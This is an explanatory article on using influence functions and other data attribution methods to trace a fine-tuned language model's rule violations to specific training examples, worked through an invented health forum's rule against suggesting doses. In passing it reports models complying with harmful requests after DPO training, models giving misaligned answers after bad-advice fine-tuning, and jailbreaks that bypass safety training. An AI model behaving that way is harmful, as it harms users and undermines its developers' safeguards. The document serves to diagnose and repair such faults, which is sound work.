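# Tracing Violations of Community Rules to Training Examples with Data Attribution

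## Community rules, violations and the training examples behind them

Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much each one contributed to a given behavior of a machine-learning model. Researchers have used these scores to look for the sources of factual statements, harmful answers and flattery in language models. The methods might also help when a community writes its own rules for a language model, someone turns the rules into training examples, and the trained model still breaks one of them. When there are thousands of examples and none is obviously at fault, the people responsible need a shortlist they can read and repair.

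A community rule is a written norm that a community has created or adopted and wants a model to follow. A violation is a model response that the community judges to break one of its rules, using its own procedure, such as a moderators' vote or a panel of members. The definition includes the community's procedure because an outsider or another model may read the same sentence differently.

### An invented forum

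In this invented example, the members of a forum for people with long-term illnesses adopt a rule that the forum's AI assistant must not suggest medication doses. Volunteers and a developer put together 4,000 training examples covering this rule and several others. The developer then fine-tunes an openly available model on them, meaning she trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. When the moderators read the assistant's answers to a set of test questions, they find that 6% suggest a dose. They want to know which of the 4,000 examples, if any, are responsible.

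### From a written rule to training data

A rule such as "do not suggest doses" has to be turned into examples before a model can learn from it in this way. The simplest kind of example is a demonstration, which pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. For example, a member asks whether she can take a second tablet tonight, and a volunteer writes an answer that gives no dose and sends her to a pharmacist. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers like that one.

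A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to give preferred responses higher scores, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. They can also train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

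Communities that already moderate human members often have a different kind of material, labeled comments. A classifier trained on such comments sorts new ones into permitted and forbidden. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, matched removed Reddit comments with the rules that moderators had cited, and *MoMoE* (2025) uses 70,000 Reddit comments labeled by whether moderators removed them. A classifier doesn't write answers, but the forum could use one to screen its assistant's answers.

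*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case of using public input to fine-tune a model. In the study, 1,002 US adults proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted on each other's proposals. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers kept those with the broadest agreement across opinion groups, merged duplicates, and reworded what remained as instructions for choosing between two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model, rather than a person, applies such instructions to choose between pairs of responses.

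A preference pair records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. If a forum volunteer preferred the warmer of two answers and that answer happened to contain a dose, the pair looks exactly like an endorsement of the dose. Some datasets keep part of the reasoning. In the collection that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes, annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Those explanations are very useful to anyone who later has to decide whether a suspicious pair is an error.

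### What fine-tuning does to the model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to give every possible next word a probability. The loss measures how badly the model currently does on a training example. For a demonstration, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each word of the written answer, summed over the words. A word given a probability of 20% adds about 1.6 to the loss, and one given 25% adds about 1.4. For a preference pair under DPO, the loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before DPO training.

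The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient for a few examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. All 4,000 forum examples therefore change the same weights, and the finished model holds no record of what each example changed, so attribution methods have to reconstruct it.

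Fine-tuning often changes only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter adds two matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training therefore takes less computation, and so does tracing, since gradients have far fewer entries. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned their test models with LoRA for this reason.

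### Three kinds of suspect

A mislabeled example has a label or preferred response that contradicts the rule as the community applies it. In one example from the forum's data, a member asks how much ibuprofen to take for a migraine. One response gives a dose in milligrams and the other refers him to a pharmacist. A tired volunteer marked the response with the dose as preferred.

A synthetic example is one that a model wrote or labeled. The forum's developer had too few demonstrations, so they had a commercial chatbot write several hundred answers about side effects, one of which ends by mentioning the usual starting dose. Many synthetic examples are good, but they are suspect because the model that produced them has its own tendencies and no member may have read them. The labels can also be wrong. For *MoMoE*, GPT-4o labeled each removed comment with the rule it broke, with 87% accuracy.

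Conflicting examples are each defensible but teach opposite responses to similar prompts. In one demonstration, a member might ask what dose the package leaflet lists, and the answer quotes the leaflet because the moderators don't count quoting as suggesting a dose. In another, a member asks how much of the same drug people normally take, and the answer declines to give a figure. A model may learn from the pair that giving figures is sometimes acceptable, without learning when. Written rules seldom settle such cases in advance. When Clifford and colleagues applied the same list of principles in two ways, with a judge model and with a majority vote over the principles, the verdicts agreed only 73% of the time. Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs between their public principles to the model.

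One example can fit more than one of these descriptions. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data. After DPO training, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. A consistent pattern among the preference pairs they traced this to was a harmful request where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. These pairs are mislabeled by the definition above. They are also synthetic, since 20 language models wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them. Swapping the two responses could correct the mislabeling, and because the pairs are synthetic, other data from the same pipeline is worth checking too.

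### Resemblance, sensitivity and cause

"Which examples are behind the violation?" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Asking which training examples are behind a violation can mean asking which ones resemble it. A text search for milligram figures would find some, and so would a comparison of the patterns of activity inside the model. But some examples that resemble a violation teach the right lesson. A demonstration in which a member mentions taking 800 mg and the assistant tells her to call her doctor looks a lot like a violation, though the assistant's answer is exemplary. For this reason *DataDignity*, which covers tracing answers to source documents, calls for tests that distinguish documents that support an answer from those that only share its topic or wording.

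Tracing a violation can also mean finding the training examples the model was sensitive to. An influence function estimates how some quantity computed from the model, such as the probability of a dose suggestion, would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, showed that influence differs from resemblance. They traced factual statements by a model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary word matching was best at finding passages that state the fact. A gradient-based score was best at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the statement, which they checked by training for one more step on each passage and measuring the change in probability. Some of those passages only mentioned common names or the same type of relation. The experiment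 covered simple facts and pretraining (the first, very large round of training), and the gap between influence and resemblance narrowed as models grew, so the result may differ for a rule in a small fine-tuning set.

Sensitivity scores also don't explain why some examples score high. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to identify examples of bad advice that raised or lowered a model's rate of misaligned answers after training, but found no convincing explanation of what distinguished the high-scoring examples.

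The forum's moderators probably want to know which training examples caused the violation, in the sense that the assistant would not have broken the rule without them. *Datamodels* (2022) makes this precise with the data counterfactual, the causal effect on a model's output of removing a chosen set of training examples. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set whose removal would have changed a classifier's decision. They suggest a use that suits a community well, which is to contest a decision by showing that the examples in the set are wrongly labeled or irrelevant. Their method often found small sets, but for simple text classifiers, which are much easier to analyze than a language model.

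A sensitivity score is not a reliable measure of cause. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Influence functions predict the effect of removing an example and retraining quite well for simple models such as logistic regression, but often badly for neural networks. Most of the gap arises because the estimate for a neural network describes a small adjustment that starts from the finished model and stays close to it, whereas retraining from scratch can produce a very different model.

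A group of examples can also cause a violation together, which scores for single examples hide. If thirty of the forum's synthetic answers mention starting doses, deleting any one of them may change nothing, although deleting all thirty might stop the violations. And if the base model already suggested doses before fine-tuning, there may be no set among the 4,000 examples that caused the violations. Finding out requires a retraining test, which means changing the suspected examples, training again and seeing whether the violation rate changes.

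These distinctions affect which examples are shortlisted. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 scoring methods on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training examples. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task. An experiment by Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, shows that resemblance can be a poor guide to which examples to remove. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on a sample of about 25,000 examples and wanted to stop it from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording. Removing the 10% of examples that attribution methods ranked highest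 did not make the model use the phrase less often.

### What researchers have and have not studied

As of December 2026, no published study appears to trace a violation of a community-written rule to the examples a language model was fine-tuned on. Huang and colleagues came closest in their use of community-written rules, but they did no tracing and had no direct measure of whether their model followed any particular principle. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow particular principles.

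The evidence on tracing comes from behaviors other than community rule violations. Xiao and Aranguri studied compliance with harmful requests. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) deals with preference labels that reward flattery or length, and *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes the filtering of toxic and biased training data. In *InfFeed*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to find doubtful labels for hate speech, irony and sarcasm. This task is similar to rule enforcement because people also disagree about such labels, but its models classify text rather than answer questions.

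Two differences matter when applying results from this literature to a community's rule. First, researchers chose the behaviors and usually had a judge model or a fixed scoring guide decide what counted, whereas a community would use its own procedure. Second, many tests rely on faults planted in the training data. Li and colleagues mixed a small set of harmful examples into a large clean one because real training data come with no list of the examples responsible to check against. Planted faults tend to be blatant and all of one type, unlike a volunteer's mistake in a patients' forum.

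How well the results transfer probably depends on the rule. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and the validation of feelings, by deleting training examples. Targeted deletion clearly beat random deletion only for refusal. A rule against suggesting doses is fairly close to refusal because it asks the assistant to decline something. A rule that asks it to be patient with newcomers looks more like the other six behaviors.

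## Turning an observed violation into something that can be traced

When the forum's moderators find that the assistant has suggested a dose, they have made a judgment about a piece of text. Attribution methods instead require a number, computed from the model, that represents the violation. This number is the target measure, and the prompts and responses used to compute it are the query set.

### Why a verdict is not enough

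In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues require the behavior of interest to be expressed as a function that takes the model's weights and returns one number. It must also be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in any weight changes the number at a definite rate. An influence function combines the gradient of this number with the gradient of each training example's loss.

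"The model broke rule 7" doesn't meet this requirement. If the developer changes one weight by a millionth, the assistant will almost always write the same answer and the moderators will give the same verdict, so the rate of change is zero. Very rarely, the change makes the assistant write a different answer and the verdict jumps from no to yes, and at that jump the rate of change is undefined.

The probability that a newly sampled answer breaks the rule changes smoothly with the weights. But computing it exactly would require moderators to judge every answer the model could write. Researchers therefore pick specific answers and compute the probability the model assigns to each.

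### Three target measures for the forum

Suppose a member writes that her joints are bad tonight and asks how many of her tablets she can take. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry you're having a rough night. Most adults take two tablets, and it helps to eat something first." Call the question q and this violating answer v.

The simplest target measure is the log-likelihood of the violating answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed:

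log p(v | q) = log p(v₁ | q) + log p(v₂ | q, v₁) + log p(v₃ | q, v₁, v₂) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the first three words, and each word's probability depends on the question and the words before it. Training examples that raise this number may have contributed to the violation.

A second option is the loss on a set of answers that follow the rule. The volunteers might write 60 compliant answers to 60 questions about doses, and the developer would compute:

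loss = −Σ log p(c | q), summed over the 60 questions and their compliant answers c

The examples to suspect are now those that raise the loss, because they make good answers less probable. The developer can use this measure before anyone has collected a violation. However, the loss also rises when the assistant drifts from the volunteers' style, so examples that teach it to answer in bullet points could rank high even if they have nothing to do with doses. The 60 answers should also stay out of the training data, or the trace will mostly return copies of them.

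The third measure is the difference between a violating and a compliant answer to the same question:

difference = log p(v | q) − log p(c | q)

For c, a moderator could edit the assistant's answer to read, "I'm sorry you're having a rough night. Your pharmacist can tell you how many, and it helps to eat something first." The query is contrastive because it compares the log-likelihoods of the violating and compliant answers. If these are −21 and −23, the difference is 2, so the model gives the violating answer about 7.4 times the probability of the compliant one.

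### Most of an answer has nothing to do with the rule

The violating answer above has 19 words, and five of them ("Most adults take two tablets") break the rule. The other 14 express sympathy and give advice about food. All 19 contribute to the log-likelihood, so a training example that taught the assistant to sympathize about a rough night can score as high as one that taught it to suggest doses. Real answers are often longer, with an even smaller share of words that break the rule.

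*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* measured this dilution. The 2026 study put some examples with incorrect answers and others with mismatched explanations into a training set. When the target measure was the average loss over the whole response, attribution was better at finding the faulty explanations than the incorrect answers. This is consistent with the answer taking up very little of a response. The study also tried narrower measures, including the loss on the explanation alone and the model's margin for the specified answer over its strongest competitor. The target measures that worked best for attribution also led to the largest improvements when the researchers acted on the scores.

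Kowal and colleagues had a related problem with the usual loss-based measure, which brought up examples tied to generic concepts in the query, so they used a direction in the model's internal activations as the target instead. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues found standard influence functions ineffective at discovering toxic training records and switched to scoring individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

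*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, deals with the irrelevant words directly. It starts from a method that compares each training example with a small set of unsafe target texts, using either gradients or the model's internal activations. The target texts contain critical tokens, which make them unsafe, and neutral tokens, such as stop words and harmless facts, which they need to be fluent. The neutral tokens make the comparison noisy, so the paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, filters this noise out of both the target texts and the training examples.

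The researchers tested it on filtering jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training) and on detecting gender bias. Denoising significantly improved the attribution methods, and the improved methods outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers. This is encouraging for communities because a set of target texts can illustrate any rule, while a moderation classifier only recognizes the categories its developers chose, which are unlikely to include "suggests a medication dose".

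Still, both tests involve familiar kinds of harm, and the critical tokens may be harder to identify for a community rule. For example, "two tablets" is critical when the assistant recommends that dose but neutral when it repeats what a member has already taken. Moderators would probably have to mark the relevant words themselves, at least in a sample.

### Contrastive queries

Comparing two answers removes much of the noise without anyone having to mark individual words. The two answers above begin with the same seven words after the same question, so those words have the same probability in both and cancel exactly. The shared advice about food at the end cancels only roughly, because different words come before it.

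Invented scores can illustrate how the contrastive query changes the ranking. Suppose one training example, a kind reply to a member who can't sleep, raises the log-likelihood of both the violating and the compliant answer by 5. Another, which mentions a usual starting dose, raises the log-likelihood of the violating answer by 3 and lowers that of the compliant answer by 1. A query with only the violating answer ranks the kind reply first, 5 to 3. The contrastive query subtracts the compliant answer's change from the violating answer's, so the kind reply scores 0 and the starting-dose example scores 4.

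Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, introduced this measure for tracing errors in generated text. They define it as a training example's influence on the faulty output minus its influence on a corrected one. Since a faulty text has many possible corrections, they use the one closest to the error, which a person can produce by editing the model's output. They add that the contrast makes little difference for a classifier with two labels, where making one label less probable makes the other more probable. But an assistant that becomes less likely to say "two tablets" may say "one or two tablets" instead.

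*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) applies the idea to a single nonsense word that a model produces after reinforcement learning. One of its targets is the gradient for a sentence containing the nonsense word minus the gradient for the same sentence with a neutral word in its place, so that fluency cancels out.

The forum could also get both answers from the assistant by asking the same question many times and sorting the replies. OpenAI did this with a model it had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. It collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies to the same prompts and compared them to find features inside the model, rather than training examples.

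There is a mathematical argument for sampling both answers. Let P be the probability that a newly sampled answer to a question breaks the rule. Then:

gradient of P = P(1 − P) × (average gradient of log p(v | q) − average gradient of log p(c | q))

The averages cover violating and compliant answers that the assistant itself produces, so with enough samples, the contrast points in the same direction as the gradient of the violation probability, which is what the moderators care about. Violating answers alone would eventually give that direction too, because the effects of words unrelated to the rule average out to zero over many answers. A single answer still includes those effects.

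Sampled answers to the same question can differ in length, tone and subject, so it takes many of them to average out these differences. Edited pairs differ in only a few words, but the assistant might never write the edited version on its own. With only a few dozen violations, edited pairs look like the better choice.

A query set doesn't always have to be large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* ranked training examples using answers to 22, 36 or all 44 of its test questions, then split each ranking into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each group. The relationship between a group's rank and its model's rate of misaligned answers was very similar for all three query sets. However, the paper was tracing a broad tendency that showed up across many questions. A rule that the assistant breaks in several unrelated ways may need a larger query set.

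### A test with a known source

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked traces against a known answer in *Under the Influence* by controlling where a behavior came from. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself", and removed the sentences with that property from a training corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, from the same starting weights. If only the first model learned the property, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences. They used influence functions to score about five million sentences and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

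They did this for four points of English grammar and for facts such as countries' capitals. The table shows the results for the largest models, with the best of three influence methods for each property. For grammar, accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings.

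| Property | Accuracy with full corpus | Accuracy with reduced corpus | Share of top ten with the property | Ordinary query compared with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | about as good |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | much worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | about as good |
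| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | much worse |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | about as good |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | about as good |

The model retrained without the "there are few" sentences still got 91.3% of the pairs right, and removing the sentences that supported known facts left most of those facts intact. The researchers therefore scored influence only on test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. In the first fact corpus, that left 52 of 601 facts.

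For "anymore" and "himself", querying with the correct sentence alone recovered far fewer of the removed sentences than querying with the contrast. The incorrect sentence alone was a weaker query than the correct one in every case. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to "herself" being just one of several possible wrong forms. In the forum's case, the violation is the behavior whose source is unknown, so the violating answer takes the place of their correct sentence. The compliant answer is then just one of many ways to comply, so using two or three compliant versions per question might help.

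Many high-scoring sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of one method's top ten sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. Ordinary word matching got a perfect score on "himself" and beat every influence method, which makes sense when a specific word identifies the property.

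These models were small, with about 125 million to 356 million weights, and the researchers trained each only once. The test covered pretraining data, not fine-tuning data. The researchers also deliberately chose properties that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, while a rule about being patient with newcomers may not have such a clear source.

### Two checks to make first

Before computing any scores, the forum should check that its moderators agree on the violations. Suppose the test had 500 questions, so the 6% is 30 answers, and three moderators reread them separately and all agree on 22. If the other eight quote a package leaflet, the disagreement is about what the rule means, which tracing training examples can't resolve. Including those eight would also mix two behaviors in one target measure, and the trace might point to good demonstrations of quoting. The moderators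 should also confirm that the edited answers comply with the rule.

The other check is whether the base model already gives these answers. The developer can ask it the same 500 questions with the same settings, and the moderators can judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the base model suggests a dose in 1% of its answers, fine-tuning has probably raised the rate, and there is something to trace. If it does so in 4%, the difference from the fine-tuned model's 6% could easily be chance with this many questions. If it does so in 30%, fine-tuning has removed most of the problem, and the forum should ask why some of it is left. Rosser and Lee made this kind of comparison by also giving their 100-question test for each behavior to the model before fine-tuning.

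The developer can also compare the models on each question by subtracting the compliant response's log-likelihood from the violating response's under both models, then keeping the questions where fine-tuning increased the difference. Xiao and Aranguri selected their queries similarly, using 150 requests that the earlier model had refused and the later one complied with. The grammar experiments also support being selective, because for three of the four properties, influence scores best distinguished learned from unlearned items when an item counted as learned only if the full model preferred the correct sentence by a wide margin and the reduced model did not prefer it at all.

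Length can distort this selection, because a longer answer usually has a lower total log-likelihood. When Sindlinger and colleagues averaged the log-likelihood over length instead of summing it, the number of "himself" items that counted as learned from the removed sentences fell from 354 to 222, and the share of correct sentences in the top ten rose from 30% to 46%. For "anymore" and similar words, the number of items fell from 33 to 8, and the share fell from 51% to 28%. Because averaging also has biases, it is safest for the moderators to keep each edited answer about as long as the original.

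## How influence functions score training examples

Once the developer has a target measure, she can use influence functions to score all 4,000 training examples from the finished model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed these functions in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on individual observations, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017.

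### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for the model's weights, N for the number of training examples, and L(zᵢ, θ) for the loss on the example zᵢ. Suppose training ends at the weights with the lowest possible average loss. Now give zᵢ a little extra emphasis, ε. (Most papers call ε a weight, but the model's adjustable numbers already have that name.) The best weights then depend on ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)

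At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradient of this expression is zero at θ(ε). Writing gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on zᵢ:

gradient of the average loss + ε gᵢ = 0

This stays true as ε moves away from zero, so the two terms must change at rates that cancel. At ε = 0, the second term grows at the rate gᵢ. The first changes only because the weights move, and its rate is H × dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian, a square table that gives the rate at which the slope for each weight changes as each other weight increases. Therefore:

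H × dθ/dε + gᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ gᵢ

The last step is the chain rule. If f is the target measure and t is its gradient, then:

score of zᵢ = df/dε = −t · H⁻¹ gᵢ

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for supervised fine-tuning, where it holds for any differentiable target.

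The formula is easiest to read from right to left. With its sign reversed, gᵢ is the direction in which the example pulls the weights. H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move in response. They move less in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples resist the change more strongly there. For example, a pull of size 1 moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, and by 10 in a direction with curvature 0.1. Finally, t selects the part of the movement that affects the violation. An example can therefore pull hard on the weights and still score close to zero if the resulting movement has little effect on f.

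A positive score here means that putting more emphasis on the example raises the target measure. For each of the forum's three target measures, the suspect examples are those with high positive scores. Sign conventions vary across papers and software. Sindlinger and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing an example. The developer can check her software's convention by scoring a violating answer as if it were a training example, with its own log-likelihood as the target. Under the convention used here, the score should be positive.

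Each example already has an emphasis of 1/N in the average, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/N. The predicted change in f is then −score/N.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The loss on a demonstration with prompt xᵢ and response yᵢ is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), and its minus sign cancels the one in the formula. With the contrastive target, the score becomes:

score = gradient of [log p(v | q) − log p(c | q)] · H⁻¹ × gradient of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

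A demonstration scores high if making its response more likely also moves the model towards the violating answer v and away from the compliant answer c.

Preference pairs need a different loss. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* works with a reward model r, whose loss on a pair depends on the margin m between the two responses:

m = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

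The function σ turns the margin into a probability that the preferred response wins. Differentiating gives:

gᵢ = −(1 − σ(m)) × [gradient of r(x, preferred) − gradient of r(x, rejected)]

The bracket sets the direction of the pull, and swapping the two responses reverses it. The factor 1 − σ(m) sets the strength. It is 0.12 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one and 0.88 when it scores it 2 points below, so the pull is about seven times as strong in the second case. This helps to explain why influence scores can expose mislabeled pairs. But if a reward model has trained long enough to memorize a wrong label, its margin on that pair is also positive, and the pull weakens.

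For DPO, the same formulas apply with r(x, y) replaced by β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], where p₀ is the model before DPO training and β is a constant the developer chooses. Since p₀ doesn't change during training, it affects the margin but adds nothing to the gradient.

If the forum trained a reward model first, the developer can use r(q, v) − r(q, c) as the target and find the pairs that led the reward model to favor responses that give doses. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed, during which the assistant might have started giving doses for other reasons.

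### Five labels and one weight

The score can be compared with the true value in a very small model. The model has one weight, θ, and outputs θ for every input. Its five training examples have the labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 might mean "suggests a dose". The loss is ½(θ − y)², and the target measure is the output, so f = θ and t = 1.

The average loss is lowest at the mean of the labels, so the fitted value is 0.2. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example labeled 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so its score is 0.8. Deleting it should change the output by −0.8/5 = −0.16, to 0.04. Refitting without it actually gives 0, the mean of the four remaining labels.

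The error comes from H, which includes the curvature of all five examples, even the one being removed. Their total curvature is 5, so the prediction divides 0.8 by 5. The four remaining examples have a total curvature of 4, and dividing by that gives the exact answer, 0.8/4 = 0.2. Statisticians call this corrected version a Newton step. It is always exact for squared loss on a model like this one, but it requires a new inverse for every set of deletions.

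Changing one of the zeros to a 1 makes the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the fitted value 0.4. Each 1 has a gradient of −0.6 and a score of 0.6, so deleting either one should lower the output by 0.12. Adding the two estimates gives a predicted output of 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 after deleting both, but the true value is again 0. The table continues the series.

| Labels | Fitted value | Score of each 1 | After deleting one 1: predicted | After deleting one 1: true | After deleting every 1: predicted | After deleting every 1: true |
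|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 |

As the number of 1s increases, the fitted value rises and each 1's score falls. Duplicates lower one another's scores because the model already fits a label that appears four times, which leaves little error for any single copy to correct, and because the other three keep the output high when one is removed. In the last row, four examples are wholly responsible for an output of 0.8, yet each has a score of only 0.2.

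A better method of scoring single examples would not solve this. In the second row, the true effect of deleting one 1 is 0.15, and twice that is 0.30, which is less than the true joint effect of 0.40. If thirty synthetic answers mention starting doses, each might rank below a single demonstration that resembles nothing else in the data, so it makes sense to group near-identical examples before reading the ranking.

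### Scores for groups

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested summed scores on larger problems. For each of five datasets, the researchers fitted a logistic regression model and built 1,700 groups of training examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Most groups were made up of examples that were alike in some way. The researchers removed each group, refitted the model and compared the result with the prediction. The sums were mostly too small, as in the table above, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The researchers also constructed cases in which this pattern doesn't hold, and they didn't test neural networks.

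So a low total can still be useful if the developer only wants to know which of several groups matters most, for instance when comparing the chatbot's answers with each volunteer's.

Two papers from 2026 try to correct the sum. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in a group. The term is positive when both examples push the target in similar directions. On six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks, the corrected estimates tracked the effects of retraining substantially better than plain sums did. The term accounts for the curvature of the target measure, so it is zero in the five-label example, where the target is a straight line in θ, and the prediction stays at 0.16.

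*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the change in curvature when examples are deleted. Ignoring this change caused the error in the five-label example. With no damping (a safeguard described below), the correction gives exactly 0 in that example. The method also splits each group into clusters, because a total near zero can mean either that no member matters much or that strong members cancel each other. In one group of handwritten digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on several classes. Splitting would be useful for a batch of synthetic answers in which some teach the assistant to give doses and others teach it to decline.

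### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights using a LoRA adapter, which left about 42 million weights to train. The Hessian for those weights alone would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, too many to store or invert in practice.

The developer only needs the product of the inverse and the target's gradient, though, not the inverse itself. She can compute H⁻¹t once and then take its dot product with the gradient of each of the 4,000 examples. Koh and Liang approximated this product iteratively, without forming the full Hessian.

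For neural networks, researchers usually also replace H with a more manageable matrix, G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. Adding λI, known as damping, increases the curvature in every direction by a small positive number λ, which prevents division by zero. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a λ of 0.1 barely changes the movement in the steep direction, from 0.1 to 0.099, but halves it in the flat one, from 10 to 5. With a very large λ, the differences in curvature stop mattering, and the ranking becomes the same as for plain gradient similarity.

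EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes G itself smaller. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have 33.6 million. A further pass over the data corrects the curvature along the directions that these matrices define. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first application of influence functions to large language models. Sindlinger and colleagues left out the extra pass in their grammar and fact experiments because it hadn't clearly improved their results.

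DataInf is a shortcut for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It approximates the Hessian as an average of one simple matrix per training example, built from that example's gradient v. Inverting the average is hard, but each simple matrix has an inverse that fits on one line, so DataInf averages those inverses instead:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nλ)) Σ [I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)]

Here n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and vᵀv is the dot product of the gradient with itself. The score then reduces to dot products between gradients, which take little compute. The result is an approximation, because the average of the inverses differs from the inverse of the average. For curvatures of 1 and 3, the first is 0.67 and the second is 0.5. The developer has no simple way to tell how much the approximation has changed her ranking.

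The remaining problem is storing the gradients. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB by shuffling its 42 million entries, applying a random projection and adding up the values in equal-sized bins, which left about 65,000 numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products that DataInf needs. For the forum's 4,000 examples, it would cut storage from 640 GB to about 1 GB. Scoring the examples against a new target would then take seconds, so the moderators could try several query sets.

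### Where fine-tuned networks depart from the derivation

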